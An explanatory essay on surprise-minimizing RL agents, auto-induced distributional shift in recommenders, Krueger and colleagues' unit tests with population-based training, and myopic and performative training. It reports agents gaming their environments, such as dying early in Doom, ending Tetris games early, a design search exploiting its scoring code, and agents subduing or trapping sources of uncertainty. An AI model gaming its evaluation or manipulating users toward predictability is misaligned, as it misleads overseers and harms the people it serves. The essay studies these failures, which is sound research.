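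One environment tested whether the agent would accept more surprise at first in order to have less later. Enemies chased the agent through a maze with a safe room, but the doors to that room moved between episodes. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. With a bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors, which raised its surprise early in the episode and lowered it much more afterwards. An agent with a discount factor of zero would have had no reason to accept the early surprise.

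The agents' good play in Doom and Tetris depended partly on changes the researchers made to stop them from ending games early. In Doom, the agents learned to die as soon as possible, because dying took them back to the familiar opening scene. The researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agents stacked pieces in a single tower to end the game early. This probably also increased their reward because log-probabilities in Tetris are never positive, so fewer frames meant fewer penalties. The researchers responded by emptying the board after each loss and letting the episode continue.

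### Why the world has to be unstable

If nothing happens until the agent acts, the agent can keep everything familiar by doing nothing. SMiRL therefore yields skills only in what Berseth and colleagues call unstable environments, where surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, for example, pieces keep falling, and an agent that ignores them soon faces a board it has never seen.

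They measured instability by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents encountered. In an unstable world, random behaviour already leads to high entropy, so a novelty seeker can add little, while a surprise minimizer can remove a lot. In a stable world, the novelty seeker makes the larger difference. The table gives each agent's entropy minus that of a random agent, and the sum of the two differences, which is negative for unstable environments.

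| Environment | Novelty seeker (RND) | SMiRL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, *DefendTheLine* | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, *TakeCover* | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

The measure depends on both the environment and how well the training worked. In another Atari game, River Raid, the SMiRL agent ended with higher entropy than the random agent, so its training had evidently failed.

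Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that works out for itself which kind of world it is in. Before each episode, a simple selection rule decides whether the agent will earn reward for low surprise or for high surprise. The rule favours whichever choice has given the higher value of

|(H − H_random) / H_random|,

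where H is the entropy of the states met in an episode and H_random is the figure for a random agent. In effect, the rule rewards the size of the distributional shift that the agent causes, whichever way it goes.

In a static maze, the agent settled on maximizing surprise and found the goal, while an agent that could only minimize surprise stood still. In Tetris, it settled on minimizing surprise and solved the game. In the third environment, the agent could catch randomly moving butterflies. On a large 32-by-32-cell map, it settled on minimizing surprise and caught more than half of them, which reduced surprise because caught butterflies stop moving.

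On a small map of 10 by 10 cells, minimizing and maximizing surprise moved the entropy about equally far from the random agent's. The agent settled on maximizing surprise, so it avoided the butterflies. When Hugessen and colleagues varied the number of butterflies on the large map, the agent avoided them if there were very many, caught nearly all of them if there were very few, and kept switching between minimizing and maximizing surprise for numbers in between.

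The designers wanted the agent to catch butterflies on both maps, so the size of an agent's influence is an unreliable measure of useful behaviour. In some Atari-style games, including Space Invaders, it is no use at all as a measure, because an agent trained on the score met states with about the same entropy as a random agent did.

### The dark room

An agent rewarded only for familiarity would seem to do best by finding a dark, empty room and staying there. Critics have long raised this objection to the free-energy principle, the theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston that also inspired SMiRL. It holds that organisms act to minimize surprise. According to the review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has restated the objection. He grants that the room would smooth out experience, but concludes that "there's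 more to life than that" because the room has limited appeal.

Defenders answer that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes H[S], the entropy of the states an agent meets, from H[S|m], the long-term surprise of those states under the agent's model m. The model contains expectations from evolution and experience, including an aversion to thirst and low blood sugar. A long stay in a dark room would be very surprising to a creature with these expectations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a human does not expect to spend long periods there, though a bat might.

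This explains why people leave dark rooms, but most of the explanation now comes from the built-in expectations. An animal that "expects" to be well fed, and acts until it is, behaves like one that wants food. If different expectations explain the human and the bat equally well, the principle can't predict how either will behave until someone specifies those expectations. The review that reports Godfrey-Smith's objection accepts much of this, saying that what an organism minimizes needs to be assessed case by case.

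The reply also doesn't apply to ordinary SMiRL, which starts each episode without any expectations. After a hundred steps in a dark room, the dark room is close to certain under its fitted distribution. Berseth and colleagues did run a version with built-in expectations, starting the distribution with Tetris boards they had chosen. These expectations served as a goal set by the designers, and the agent arranged its blocks to match, for example in a checkerboard.

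A model trained only to predict clicks is like the SMiRL agent without chosen boards. Nothing built into it specifies what readers should be like, so the free-energy reply gives no reason to think it would avoid the equivalent of a dark room, such as a readership that clicks on only one thing.

### Hiding, holding steady and subduing

An agent can lower its surprise by moving to a quieter place, by holding its own state steady against disturbances, or by reducing the variation around it. SMiRL agents did all three. The agent that searched for the safe room was moving to a quieter place, and so, in a sense, were those that died to return to the opening scene. The robots on the cliff and the pedestal held themselves steady, as did the agent that dodged fireballs, which kept its own view stable while the enemies went on firing. The agents that cleared rows in Tetris and caught butterflies reduced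 the variation around them.

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, studied when an agent hides from disturbances and when it subdues them. Their simplest test has an empty room and a busy one, where particles move until the agent tags them, which stops them permanently. The larger version has five particles on a 15 by 15 grid, and the agent sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it. A SMiRL agent that fits its distribution to what it sees often hid in the empty room, because particles it couldn't see did not lower its reward.

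Rhinehart and colleagues' method, IC2, gives the agent a learned model of the world that includes things out of view. The model produces a belief, a probability distribution over where everything is. The agent aims to minimize the entropy of its average belief over the episode. This entropy is low only if the agent knows where each particle is and the particle stays there. In practice, the agent's reward falls as its current belief diverges from the average of its beliefs so far.

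Hiding no longer helps much, because the agent remains uncertain about a particle left moving in the other room. IC2 agents sought out the particles and stopped them. In a Doom arena, they usually turned in one direction and shot the monsters they found, without being rewarded for it. In a third environment, they froze a bouncing box.

Small changes in the reward changed the agents' behaviour. Agents rewarded for gaining information found the moving objects and watched them without interfering. One variant shot the monsters in view and then looked back and forth over the area it had just cleared, avoiding the rest of the arena. Another variant pinned the box against a wall without freezing it.

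The agent also has no reason to control an object until it knows the object exists. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to explore places where the model predicted badly. Knowing more about the world made their agents more inclined to interfere with it. The comparison is fairly small, with three training runs per method and 50 trials of each, but the difference in behaviour is clear.

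SMiRL and IC2 reward sameness, which is a stricter demand than predictability. A light that alternates between red and green is perfectly predictable, yet a distribution fitted to its past colours gives each a probability of one half, so its surprise never falls. A click predictor that sees a reader's history would have no trouble with a reader who alternated in this way. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, use a reward closer to the predictor's situation. Their agent maximizes

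(expected discounted task reward) − k · (entropy rate),

where the entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next state given the states before it, and k sets how much predictability matters. The purpose is to make robots whose movements people can anticipate.

On a simulated highway with k = 1, the agent drove about 10% slower than one trained on the task alone and stopped overtaking. Its episodes lasted longer, and its total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9. But seeking predictability lowered the reward of a simulated four-legged robot, which earned 1,218 with k = 0.5 instead of 3,014.

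Two small tasks show the difference between avoiding unpredictability and removing it. In one, part of the floor was slippery, and each step there had a 35% chance of spinning the robot in a random direction. The predictability-seeking agent took the dry path around it, while the ordinary agent did not learn to. In the other, moving obstacles stood between the robot and its goal, and the robot could turn them off with a switch for a small loss of reward. The ordinary agent tried to weave through the obstacles, while the predictability-seeking agent consistently went to the switch first. Jarne Ornia and colleagues had asked for predictable movement from the robot, and stopping the obstacles was the easiest way to achieve it.

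A recommender can also hide from unpredictable readers or subdue them. It can hide by driving erratic readers away, the equivalent of moving to a quiet place, which appears as covariate shift. It can subdue the readers who stay by narrowing their tastes, which appears as concept shift. As with the robots, which one it does would depend on what it can affect and how difficult each option is.

The agents in these experiments subdued blocks, particles, butterflies and monsters in simple simulations, and no people were involved. Rhinehart and colleagues write that several robots trained this way and placed together would probably learn to trap or disable one another, since each is a source of uncertainty to the rest. They also warn that, without safeguards, such an agent might trap or destroy living things unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its uncertainty more.

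## Which training methods exploit the incentive in test environments

SMiRL and related agents were rewarded for predictability, so it isn't surprising that they sought it. A recommender's designers ask only for accuracy or clicks, and whether it also learns to change its readers depends on how they train it. Krueger and colleagues studied this with two very small problems they call unit tests, after the short checks programmers run on single pieces of code. In both, a learner can give up some performance now to make its next step easier, and it passes if it doesn't learn to do this. They also built a simulated news site to see whether methods that failed the tests caused more distributional shift there.

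### A guess that makes the next one easier

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. It receives no inputs, so it can only learn one guess for each number. The number y₂ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number y₁ also has mean 0, but its variance depends on a hidden state s. If s = 1, the variance is σ², and if s = 0, y₁ is always 0. The loss is the squared error, so the best guess for the current step is 0 for both numbers.

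However, the guess for y₂ also sets the next state. If it is above 0.5, s will be 0 at the next step, and otherwise it will be 1. A guess just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on y₂ from 1 to about 1.25, but it removes an expected error of σ² from y₁ one step later. Guessing high therefore lowers the total error over time if σ² is greater than 0.25. With σ² = 1, a learner that always guesses 0 for both numbers has an average total error of 2. Always guessing slightly above 0.5 for y₂ instead reduces this to about 1.25.

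Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, cannot learn to exploit this incentive because its updates don't account for the effect of the guess for y₂ on the next y₁. After each step, SGD moves the guesses in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that step. For y₂, this means moving towards the value that just came up, which is 0 on average.

The guess does wander around 0, and how far it wanders depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each move. If every update moves the guess a fiftieth of the way towards the latest y₂, it will almost never exceed 0.5. If every update moves it a fifth of the way, it will be above 0.5 about 7% of the time by chance. These accidents are harmless for a single learner, because the next updates pull the guess back. They matter when another process selects among learners. (The paper gives the learning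 rate as 0.001 in one place and as a range from 0.01 to 1 in another, so it is unclear how often such accidents happened.)

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary game, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the agent plays against itself from one step earlier, and its rewards are as follows.

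| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability p averages (p − 1)/2 per step, which is −1/2 if it always defects and 0 if it always cooperates.

Cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by 1/2 and adds a discounted reward of γ at the next step, where γ is the discount factor, so it is worthwhile if γ is above 1/2. The agents in the test have γ = 0, so they should defect. Cooperation therefore counts as failure, which reverses the game's usual lesson. It corresponds to a recommender showing a lurid story that loses a click today but brings more clicks later.

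The agent doesn't observe its last move, and its policy is a single number that determines how likely it is to defect. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. Defecting earns 1/2 more reward immediately, whatever the agent did last, so the updates make defection more likely on average.

Both of these plain learners passed. SGD and REINFORCE almost never gave up present performance for an easier next step.

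### Adding an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues then put the same learners inside population-based training (PBT), which Max Jaderberg and others introduced in 2017. It works as follows:

1. Several learners train side by side for T steps, each in its own copy of the environment. T is the *interval*.
2. PBT scores every learner.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. The copies include both the parameters and the settings, such as the learning rate.
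4. It randomly changes everyone's settings a little, leaves the parameters alone, and starts the next interval.

The tests used population-based training (PBT) to tune the learning rate, which is an ordinary thing to automate. But PBT also copies parameters between learners, so it spreads whatever the best learners do. Most methods for tuning settings have less control, because they can affect a learner's parameters only through its settings, and many act once per training run, whereas PBT acts many times.

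PBT scored each learner only on its loss or reward at the last step of the interval. It therefore didn't add up performance over time, and it used the same metric as the plain learners.

With population-based training (PBT), many of the learners now failed. Their guesses for y₂ rose in the supervised test, and they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Failures became more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between PBT steps. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma, and found that PBT produced cooperation only when the population was large enough and the interval was short enough.

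Population-based training (PBT) was expected to produce more cooperation with a larger population and a shorter interval between PBT steps. A large population is more likely to contain an outlier that does unusually well by cooperating, which PBT then copies. A short interval gives PBT more chances to act and leaves fewer ordinary updates in between, each of which pulls the learners back towards defection.

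### Why selection favours the cooperators

One explanation is that an outer loop optimizes over a longer time scale than the learners inside it. This can't be the whole explanation, because PBT also produced cooperation with T = 1, when it scored and copied learners after every step.

Krueger and colleagues think PBT also exploits a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it is in. A learner that is likely to cooperate now was probably likely to cooperate one step ago, so it tends to get the higher rewards in the bottom row of the table. By the formula above, a learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05 on any given step, and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. PBT compares whole learners, so given enough of them, it can detect this difference from a single step's rewards. REINFORCE instead compares one learner's possible actions, and defecting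 earns 1/2 more than cooperating.

They illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate and earn 0. The learners are trained only by PBT, with an interval of 1. If learner A switches to defecting, it earns 1/2, the best score, so PBT copies it over learner B. At the next step, B also earns 1/2 because the last move in its environment was cooperation. But A's last move was defection, so A now earns −1/2. PBT then copies B over A, which changes nothing because both defect.

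A few steps later, A and B both earn −1/2 while the other three still earn 0. PBT overwrites one of the defectors with a cooperator and soon does the same to the other. Defection earns more than cooperation for one step in each environment and less after that, so the population returns to cooperating.

To check that the time scale can also matter by itself, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the summed reward of the last T steps. The agents again cooperated, but only when T was greater than 1. This is probably because each cooperation gives up some reward immediately and brings a larger gain one step later, but the gain from the last cooperation arrives after the interval has ended. Over T steps from the same starting state, constant cooperation yields T/2 − 1 more total reward than constant defection, which is a loss of 1/2 at T = 1, no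 difference at T = 2 and a gain of 4 at T = 10.

So the failures aren't unique to PBT. Shortening the interval is also an unreliable precaution, since it removed cooperation under the REINFORCE outer loop but increased it under PBT.

### Q-learning with no outer loop

The control experiment for the correlation used Q-learning, which has no outer loop. Q-learning keeps an estimate of how good each action is, called its Q-value. With γ = 0, the Q-value is just the average reward that has followed that action. The agent took the action with the higher Q-value 90% of the time and picked at random otherwise.

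If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected last time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and it would learn to defect. But the agent's habits determine how often each state occurs. Most cooperative moves in a run of cooperation earn 0, while most defections in a run of defection earn −1/2. The average for each action therefore mixes the effect of taking it once with the effect of taking it habitually.

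In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. Three of the first five runs failed in this way, with the agent cooperating in about 80 to 90% of steps. In the failed runs, the Q-values for both actions hovered around −0.07. In the other runs, where the agent learned to defect, the Q-values were about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

The near-tie between the agent's estimates for cooperating and defecting sustains itself. While the agent is cooperating, its occasional random defections mostly earn 1/2 and raise the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is higher, the agent starts to defect regularly, but only the first defection of the streak earns 1/2 and the rest earn −1/2. The estimate for defecting soon falls below the other, and the agent goes back to cooperating. The usual runs lasted 3,000 steps, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000, though Krueger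 and colleagues have no proof that it would last forever.

Without a special start, the Q-learning agent always learned to defect. For that start, the agent was given one artificial memory, of a defection that followed a defection and earned −1/2, and the opening state was set to cooperation. The memory lowers the agent's initial estimate for defecting, and the opening state means that a first cooperative move earns 0 instead of −1. The experiment therefore shows that a learner with γ = 0 can end up investing in its future inputs, but it gives no reason to think that Q-learning usually does.

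A theoretical paper published a year later, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), helps explain what happened. It studies agents whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take an opaque box alone or with a second box that visibly contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if he expects the player to leave the $1,000. For any given prediction, taking both boxes earns more, but players disposed to take only the opaque box end up richer.

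The prisoner's dilemma test has the same structure as Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. Multiplying the test's four rewards by 10 and adding 10 gives 0, 10, 5 and 15, the payoffs in Newcomb's problem. Cooperating corresponds to taking one box. The only difference is that the reward in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's current probabilities, while the reward in the test depends on the agent's last move.

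Bell and colleagues prove that a learner that relies on Q-values can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that every action the policy takes is the best available to an agent with that policy. The proof assumes that the learner keeps trying every action, though less and less often, and that its Q-values become accurate if its policy settles. Constant defection is ratifiable, but constant cooperation is not, because a constant cooperator would always earn 1/2 more by defecting. If the theorem applies to the cooperating Q-learners, they can't have settled on cooperation, and they did keep switching. Bell and colleagues also show that some learners never settle on a policy, though the share of time they spend on each action may still settle.

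The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the agent in the unit test, because that agent explored at a constant rate. But it suggests that the observed cooperation is a balance between two competing estimates, which might break down if the agent gradually stopped exploring.

Researchers who work on Newcomb's problem often consider the myopic answer a mistake. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly, instead of learning only the values of single actions. For small Newcomb-like problems, it implements an agent that plans for the worst expected outcome among the possibilities the agent considers. An agent that chose well among whole policies would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma test and so fail it. Whether that is a defect depends on whether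 the designers wanted the agent to influence its later inputs.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping* as a remedy. N learners train in N copies of the environment. At each step, every learner takes one action in its current copy, receives its reward, and moves to the next copy in a fixed rotation. If N is larger than the interval T, the outer loop acts before any learner returns to a copy it has already changed.

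A learner that cooperates now pays the cost of 1/2, but the learner that arrives after it collects the benefit of 1. Suppose a share q of the preceding moves were cooperative. A learner that cooperates with probability p then averages

q − p/2 − 1/2.

Without swapping, q would equal p, and a learner would raise its score by cooperating more. Swapping makes q depend on the other learners, so cooperating only lowers a learner's own score and raises a competitor's. PBT copies the learners that score best relative to the rest, so it now favours defectors.

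In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of the plain learners. It also worked for Q-learning, where no run ended with the agent mostly cooperating. This makes sense because a learner that keeps moving between copies of the environment no longer encounters the results of its own past behaviour.

Context swapping worked less well for small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and T = 1, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time, possibly because population-based training (PBT) soon fills a small population with near-identical copies. A cooperator then often enters an environment that its copy has just left, which partly restores the correlation between policy and state.

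The method assumes that the copies don't influence each other and are similar enough for one policy to suit them all. A news site could divide its readers into groups and rotate its recommenders among them, but readers in different groups would still talk to each other. A full rotation must also take longer than the period over which the site judges its recommenders, so a site that scored them after 30 daily rounds would need more than 30 groups.

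### The simulated news site

The unit tests contain nothing that resembles a reader. Krueger and colleagues therefore built a simulated news site with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. Each reader type x has a loyalty g(x), which determines how often readers of that type visit, and an interest W(x, y) in each article type y. At every step:

1. The simulation draws a visitor, with the more loyal types more likely to come.
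2. The recommender, a small neural network, receives the visitor's type and chooses an article type ŷ for the top of the page.
3. The visitor clicks on an article, with the more interesting types more likely to get the click. The recommender trains on this click.
4. The type's loyalty and interests change.

The changes follow two rules:

g(x) ← g(x) + α₁ · W(x, ŷ)

W(x, ŷ) ← W(x, ŷ) + α₂

The loyalty rule produces covariate shift by making readers who liked the top article come back more often and those who disliked it come back less often. The interest rule produces concept shift by making readers more interested in whatever type of article the site put at the top, even if they didn't click on it. The simulation then rescales the reader type's interests so that their squares add up to 1, so increased interest in one type of article reduces interest in the others. In the main experiment,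 α₁ was 0.03 and α₂ was 0.003.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders. The recommenders in a trial all started with the same readership, but their readerships diverged during training. They ran each trial once with PBT and once without, using the same random seeds. PBT scored the recommenders on accuracy every 10 steps and had no settings to tune, so it only replaced less accurate recommenders with copies of more accurate ones.

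The readership changed even without PBT because the rules guarantee it. After a few hundred steps, nearly all readers typically belonged to a single type. With PBT, the mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and the interests ended up further from where they started. Accuracy also rose faster and reached a higher level.

PBT might speed up the shift just by speeding up learning. A recommender that learns faster shows people more of what they like, which raises their loyalty faster under the environment's rules. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. They measured covariate shift by comparing the initial and current mix of readers using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They measured concept shift by the angle between a reader type's initial and current interests.

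Recommenders trained with PBT caused more shift of both kinds than equally accurate ones trained without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals. PBT's recommenders also reached any given accuracy in fewer steps, so their readers had less time to change, which may explain the smaller shift below 60% more simply.

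The comparison above 60% accuracy is the better evidence that selection favoured the shift itself, but accuracy depends on both how well a recommender predicts and how predictable its readers have become. Recommenders with the same accuracy may therefore differ in both. A cleaner test would measure each recommender's accuracy on a fresh set of readers. If PBT's advantage shrank, the reduction would show how much of it came from changing its readers.

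The published rules convert interests into click probabilities with the softmax formula, which gives each article a weight proportional to e raised to the reader's interest in it. When the squares of ten interests add up to 1, this formula can't give any article more than about 24% of the clicks, so no recommender could be 60% accurate. The code presumably sharpened the click probabilities in a way the published rules leave out, and anyone who wants to reproduce the 60% threshold would have to find out how.

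The results were qualitatively the same for other values of α₁ and α₂, as long as the initial mix of readers was roughly even and α₁ was larger than α₂. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that PBT can exploit the shift only if interests change slowly, because a recommender has to relearn its predictions when interests change but not when the mix of readers does.

In this environment, context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or amount of shift when combined with PBT, and it hampered learning without PBT. Krueger and colleagues had doubted that the method suited this environment, because the groups of readers diverge and a recommender that works for one group may not work for another. Real groups of readers would diverge too, so this failure is more relevant to a real news site than the method's success in the unit tests.

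### What carries over to real systems

Krueger and colleagues deliberately built the opportunity to cause shift into all three environments. The experiments show that adding a routine tuning method to a learner that behaves as intended can change its behavior, even when its metric stays the same. One working example is enough to establish this, even if it is artificial. The experiments can't show that real readers are this easy to change, or that changing them would make a recommender noticeably more accurate.

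The tests are also unusually favourable to selection. A learner in the prisoner's dilemma starts with a random probability of defecting, so about half of the initial population already cooperates more often than not. The full benefit of cooperating arrives one step later. On a real site, the first recommender to make its readers more predictable might do so only slightly and over months, and PBT would have to separate that gain from all the other variation in accuracy. A long interval would give the gain time to appear, but PBT worked best in the tests when intervals were short.

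A failed test also doesn't show that the learner plans ahead. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma is a single number and can't represent the future. A commenter on *Non-myopia stories*, an essay about why an AI system might come to care about more than its current training episode, argues that an outer loop selects behaviours that led to high scores in the past. Those behaviours need not include working out what will lead to high scores next. Another commenter replies that a learner able to plan would outcompete one that can't, so strong enough selection should favour planning. Whether a recommender plans may matter little to its readers at first, since an unplanned habit can change them just as much. It matters more if conditions change, because a planner could find new ways to influence people, while a habit would just continue.

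Engineers who keep whichever version does best also act as an outer loop. *Non-myopia stories* calls their selection fairly weak compared with a formal method such as PBT and says it is unclear whether it is strong enough to matter. In the unit tests, the population had to be large for the outer loop to exploit the incentive, which suggests that a team comparing five versions by hand faces little risk.

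Automation is making that comparison less reassuring. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube in which language models propose, train and test changes to the video recommender. At the inner level, gradient descent optimizes a stand-in reward built from what viewers do within a session. The outer level searches for the design that does best on the measures YouTube cares about, which take days or weeks to observe. One language-model agent generates candidates and scores them on logged data. Another ranks the candidates each day and chooses which to try on live users and which trials to end. Several of the resulting changes are now part of YouTube's production system.

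This system resembles the arrangement that failed the unit tests, in that a slow outer loop chooses among learners by results that they can affect through their influence on users. The outer loop keeps designs instead of copying trained parameters, which makes exploitation less likely because a behaviour can spread only if a design reliably produces it. But the agents can also rewrite the reward that the recommender trains on, which PBT could not do, and this makes exploitation more likely. Wang and colleagues intend the system to serve long-term user satisfaction, and it operates under limits on how far other measures may move. However, a design that raised satisfaction by making viewers easier to satisfy would rank just as well as one that found them better videos.

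*DualEvolve* (2026) describes an automated search for recommender designs. When the search had full access to the details of its own evaluation, one of two runs adopted scoring shortcuts in 25 of its 28 designs, and the winning design's validation score reached 1.70 on a scale with a theoretical maximum of 1. The other run used no shortcuts, and neither did any of the 112 designs from searches with partial or no access. The shortcuts exploited the scoring code and didn't involve changing users, so this isn't a case of ADS. But as in the Q-learning result, the same procedure behaved as intended in one run and not in another, so a single clean run would have been weak evidence that the procedure was safe.

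Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has published code that reproduces parts of the prisoner's dilemma experiment. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*, by one of the original paper's authors, proposes giving the same test to large language models. A system is consequence-blind if it doesn't choose its outputs for their effects on the world. Training a model to predict text seems likely to produce such a system, and the test could check whether it does.

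The unit tests are hard to apply to language models because they evaluate learning algorithms, and a language model has already finished most of its learning. The experimenter has to tell the model the goal, and how they do so could influence the answer. The model has also read a lot of text by people who cooperate for future gain. If it cooperates, it may be imitating them, which would reveal little about what its training rewarded. The author suggests moving the test far from the training data, perhaps by writing it in an invented language, and checking that imitation no longer explains the answers.

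## Whether myopic training removes the incentive

The plain learners in the unit tests did not give up any reward to make their next step easier. The argument for myopic training is that this should hold generally, because a changed input distribution benefits the learner only later, and a learner trained only on its immediate reward gets no signal to cause the change.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what in a decision. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by setting that thing directly. An ordinary reinforcement learner has control incentives over every later state and reward in the episode, while a myopic one has them only over the current state and reward. The result doesn't depend on what the agent knows, so a myopic agent might predict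 perfectly how a reader would change and still gain nothing by changing her.

Myopic training is attractive mainly because it can work without anyone recognizing manipulation. A company has to notice bad behaviour before penalizing it, but Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive discourages a whole class of strategies, including those nobody has thought of. The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of a system scored on how well it imitates a person. A far-sighted imitator might hand the person a simple plan, because someone carrying out a simple plan is easy to imitate. An imitator with a discount factor of zero has no reason to do this.

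### Selection on later results

The argument applies only to the signal that reaches the learner. In the unit tests, population-based training restored the incentive by copying the learners that did best. Oesterheld and colleagues expect the same result from a search over training settings that evaluates each candidate by its accumulated score. Such a search would favour learning algorithms that account for their own influence, even if none of the individual updates did.

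Extending the finding to the other ways companies choose between models requires inference. The outer loops in the tests could exploit the incentive because the candidates affected their inputs differently, were scored after those effects had appeared, and mostly received inputs they had changed themselves.

Model selection on old data doesn't meet the last two conditions. If engineers compare ten recommenders on last month's clicks, all ten are tested on the same readers, and none has influenced them. The comparison therefore can't reward a recommender for changing its readers.

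A/B tests can meet all the conditions. Suppose version A gets 100 clicks a day from its group of readers. Version B gets 97 on the first day, and its daily count rises by half a click each day as its readers form a habit. After one week, A leads 700 clicks to 689.5, but after two weeks, B leads 1,403.5 to 1,400. A company that tests for two weeks will therefore launch the habit-forming version, even if both versions were trained with a discount factor of zero.

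The company could instead reassign its readers to A or B at random every day. Both versions would then serve readers with the same mixture of habits, and B would stay three clicks behind. This is context swapping applied to an A/B test, but it would also conceal slow benefits that readers would welcome, such as a version that gradually introduces them to subjects they turn out to love.

Repeated retraining is less of a worry. Each new model fits reader behaviour that the previous model influenced, but the procedure doesn't compare alternative histories of that behaviour, so it doesn't favour models that make readers easier for later models to predict. Selection occurs when engineers judge the procedure by its long-run results. If they keep a switch from weekly to daily retraining because accuracy rose over the following quarter, they may have picked the schedule that made readers more habitual.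 A company makes few such decisions in a year, so this selection is probably weak.

### When a forecast affects its own score

Shortening the horizon doesn't remove the incentive to influence outcomes when the influence takes effect before scoring. For example, a newspaper publishes a forecast of a bank run on Monday, depositors react during the week, and the newspaper scores the forecast on Friday. The incentive remains even with a discount factor of zero, because the forecast's effect is already part of the immediate reward.

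A discount factor of zero limits the horizon to one step, but a step can be long. If a site scores each recommendation by whether the reader is still visiting 30 days later, even a myopic learner is optimizing for an outcome a month away.

What matters in these cases is how training computes its updates. Let p be the forecast and q = f(p) the probability of a run once depositors have read it. The slope of the expected score S(p, f(p)) has two parts:

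∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂q) · f′(p).

The first part is the gain there would be from changing the forecast if depositors didn't react. The second is the gain from their reaction. For the quadratic score with two outcomes, the parts are 4(f(p) − p) and (4p − 2) · f′(p). In the earlier bank example, where the accurate forecasts were 10%, 60% and 90%, the first part is zero at 90% and the second is about 1.02. Starting at 90%, a learner that follows the whole slope therefore raises its forecast, while one that follows only the first part stays at 90%.

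Stochastic gradient descent follows only the first part. Once the outcome is known, it treats that outcome as fixed and adjusts the model toward forecasts that would have scored better. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as putting a stop-gradient on the outcome, after the programming command that makes training treat a quantity as a constant.

Policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE follow the full gradient, because the scores they learn from reflect the forecasts' effects on depositors. Q-learning's estimates also reflect these effects, so with enough exploration Q-learning finds the performative optimum.

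Three teams could therefore give their systems the same bank, the same scoring rule and a discount factor of zero, and get three different results. If the forecast starts at 10%, gradient descent on the observed outcomes keeps it at about 10%. A policy gradient that tries only nearby forecasts lowers it to about 3%, the best forecast in that range. A Q-learner that tries every forecast ends up announcing that a run is certain.

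A designer who wants a forecaster to ignore its influence has to check the training method as well as the horizon. Myopic reinforcement learning hides the incentive to affect later steps, but it doesn't make the forecaster ignore its influence.

### Where training that ignores its influence ends up

The simplest method that takes outcomes as given is *repeated risk minimization*. The company publishes a forecast, observes what happens, publishes the forecast that best fits those outcomes, and repeats. Under a strictly proper rule with plenty of data, the best fit is the true probability, so each new forecast is f applied to the previous one. The procedure can only stop at a fixed point, which for a strictly proper rule is the same as a performatively stable forecast.

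Applying it to the bank gives the following forecasts.

| Round | Starting at 50% | Starting at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |

Forecasts that start below 60% converge to 10%, and those that start above it converge to 90%. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by the slope of f. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so nearby forecasts move toward those points. It is 1.225 at 60%, so nearby forecasts move away. If the slope of f is always between -1 and 1, there is only one fixed point and every forecast converges to it.

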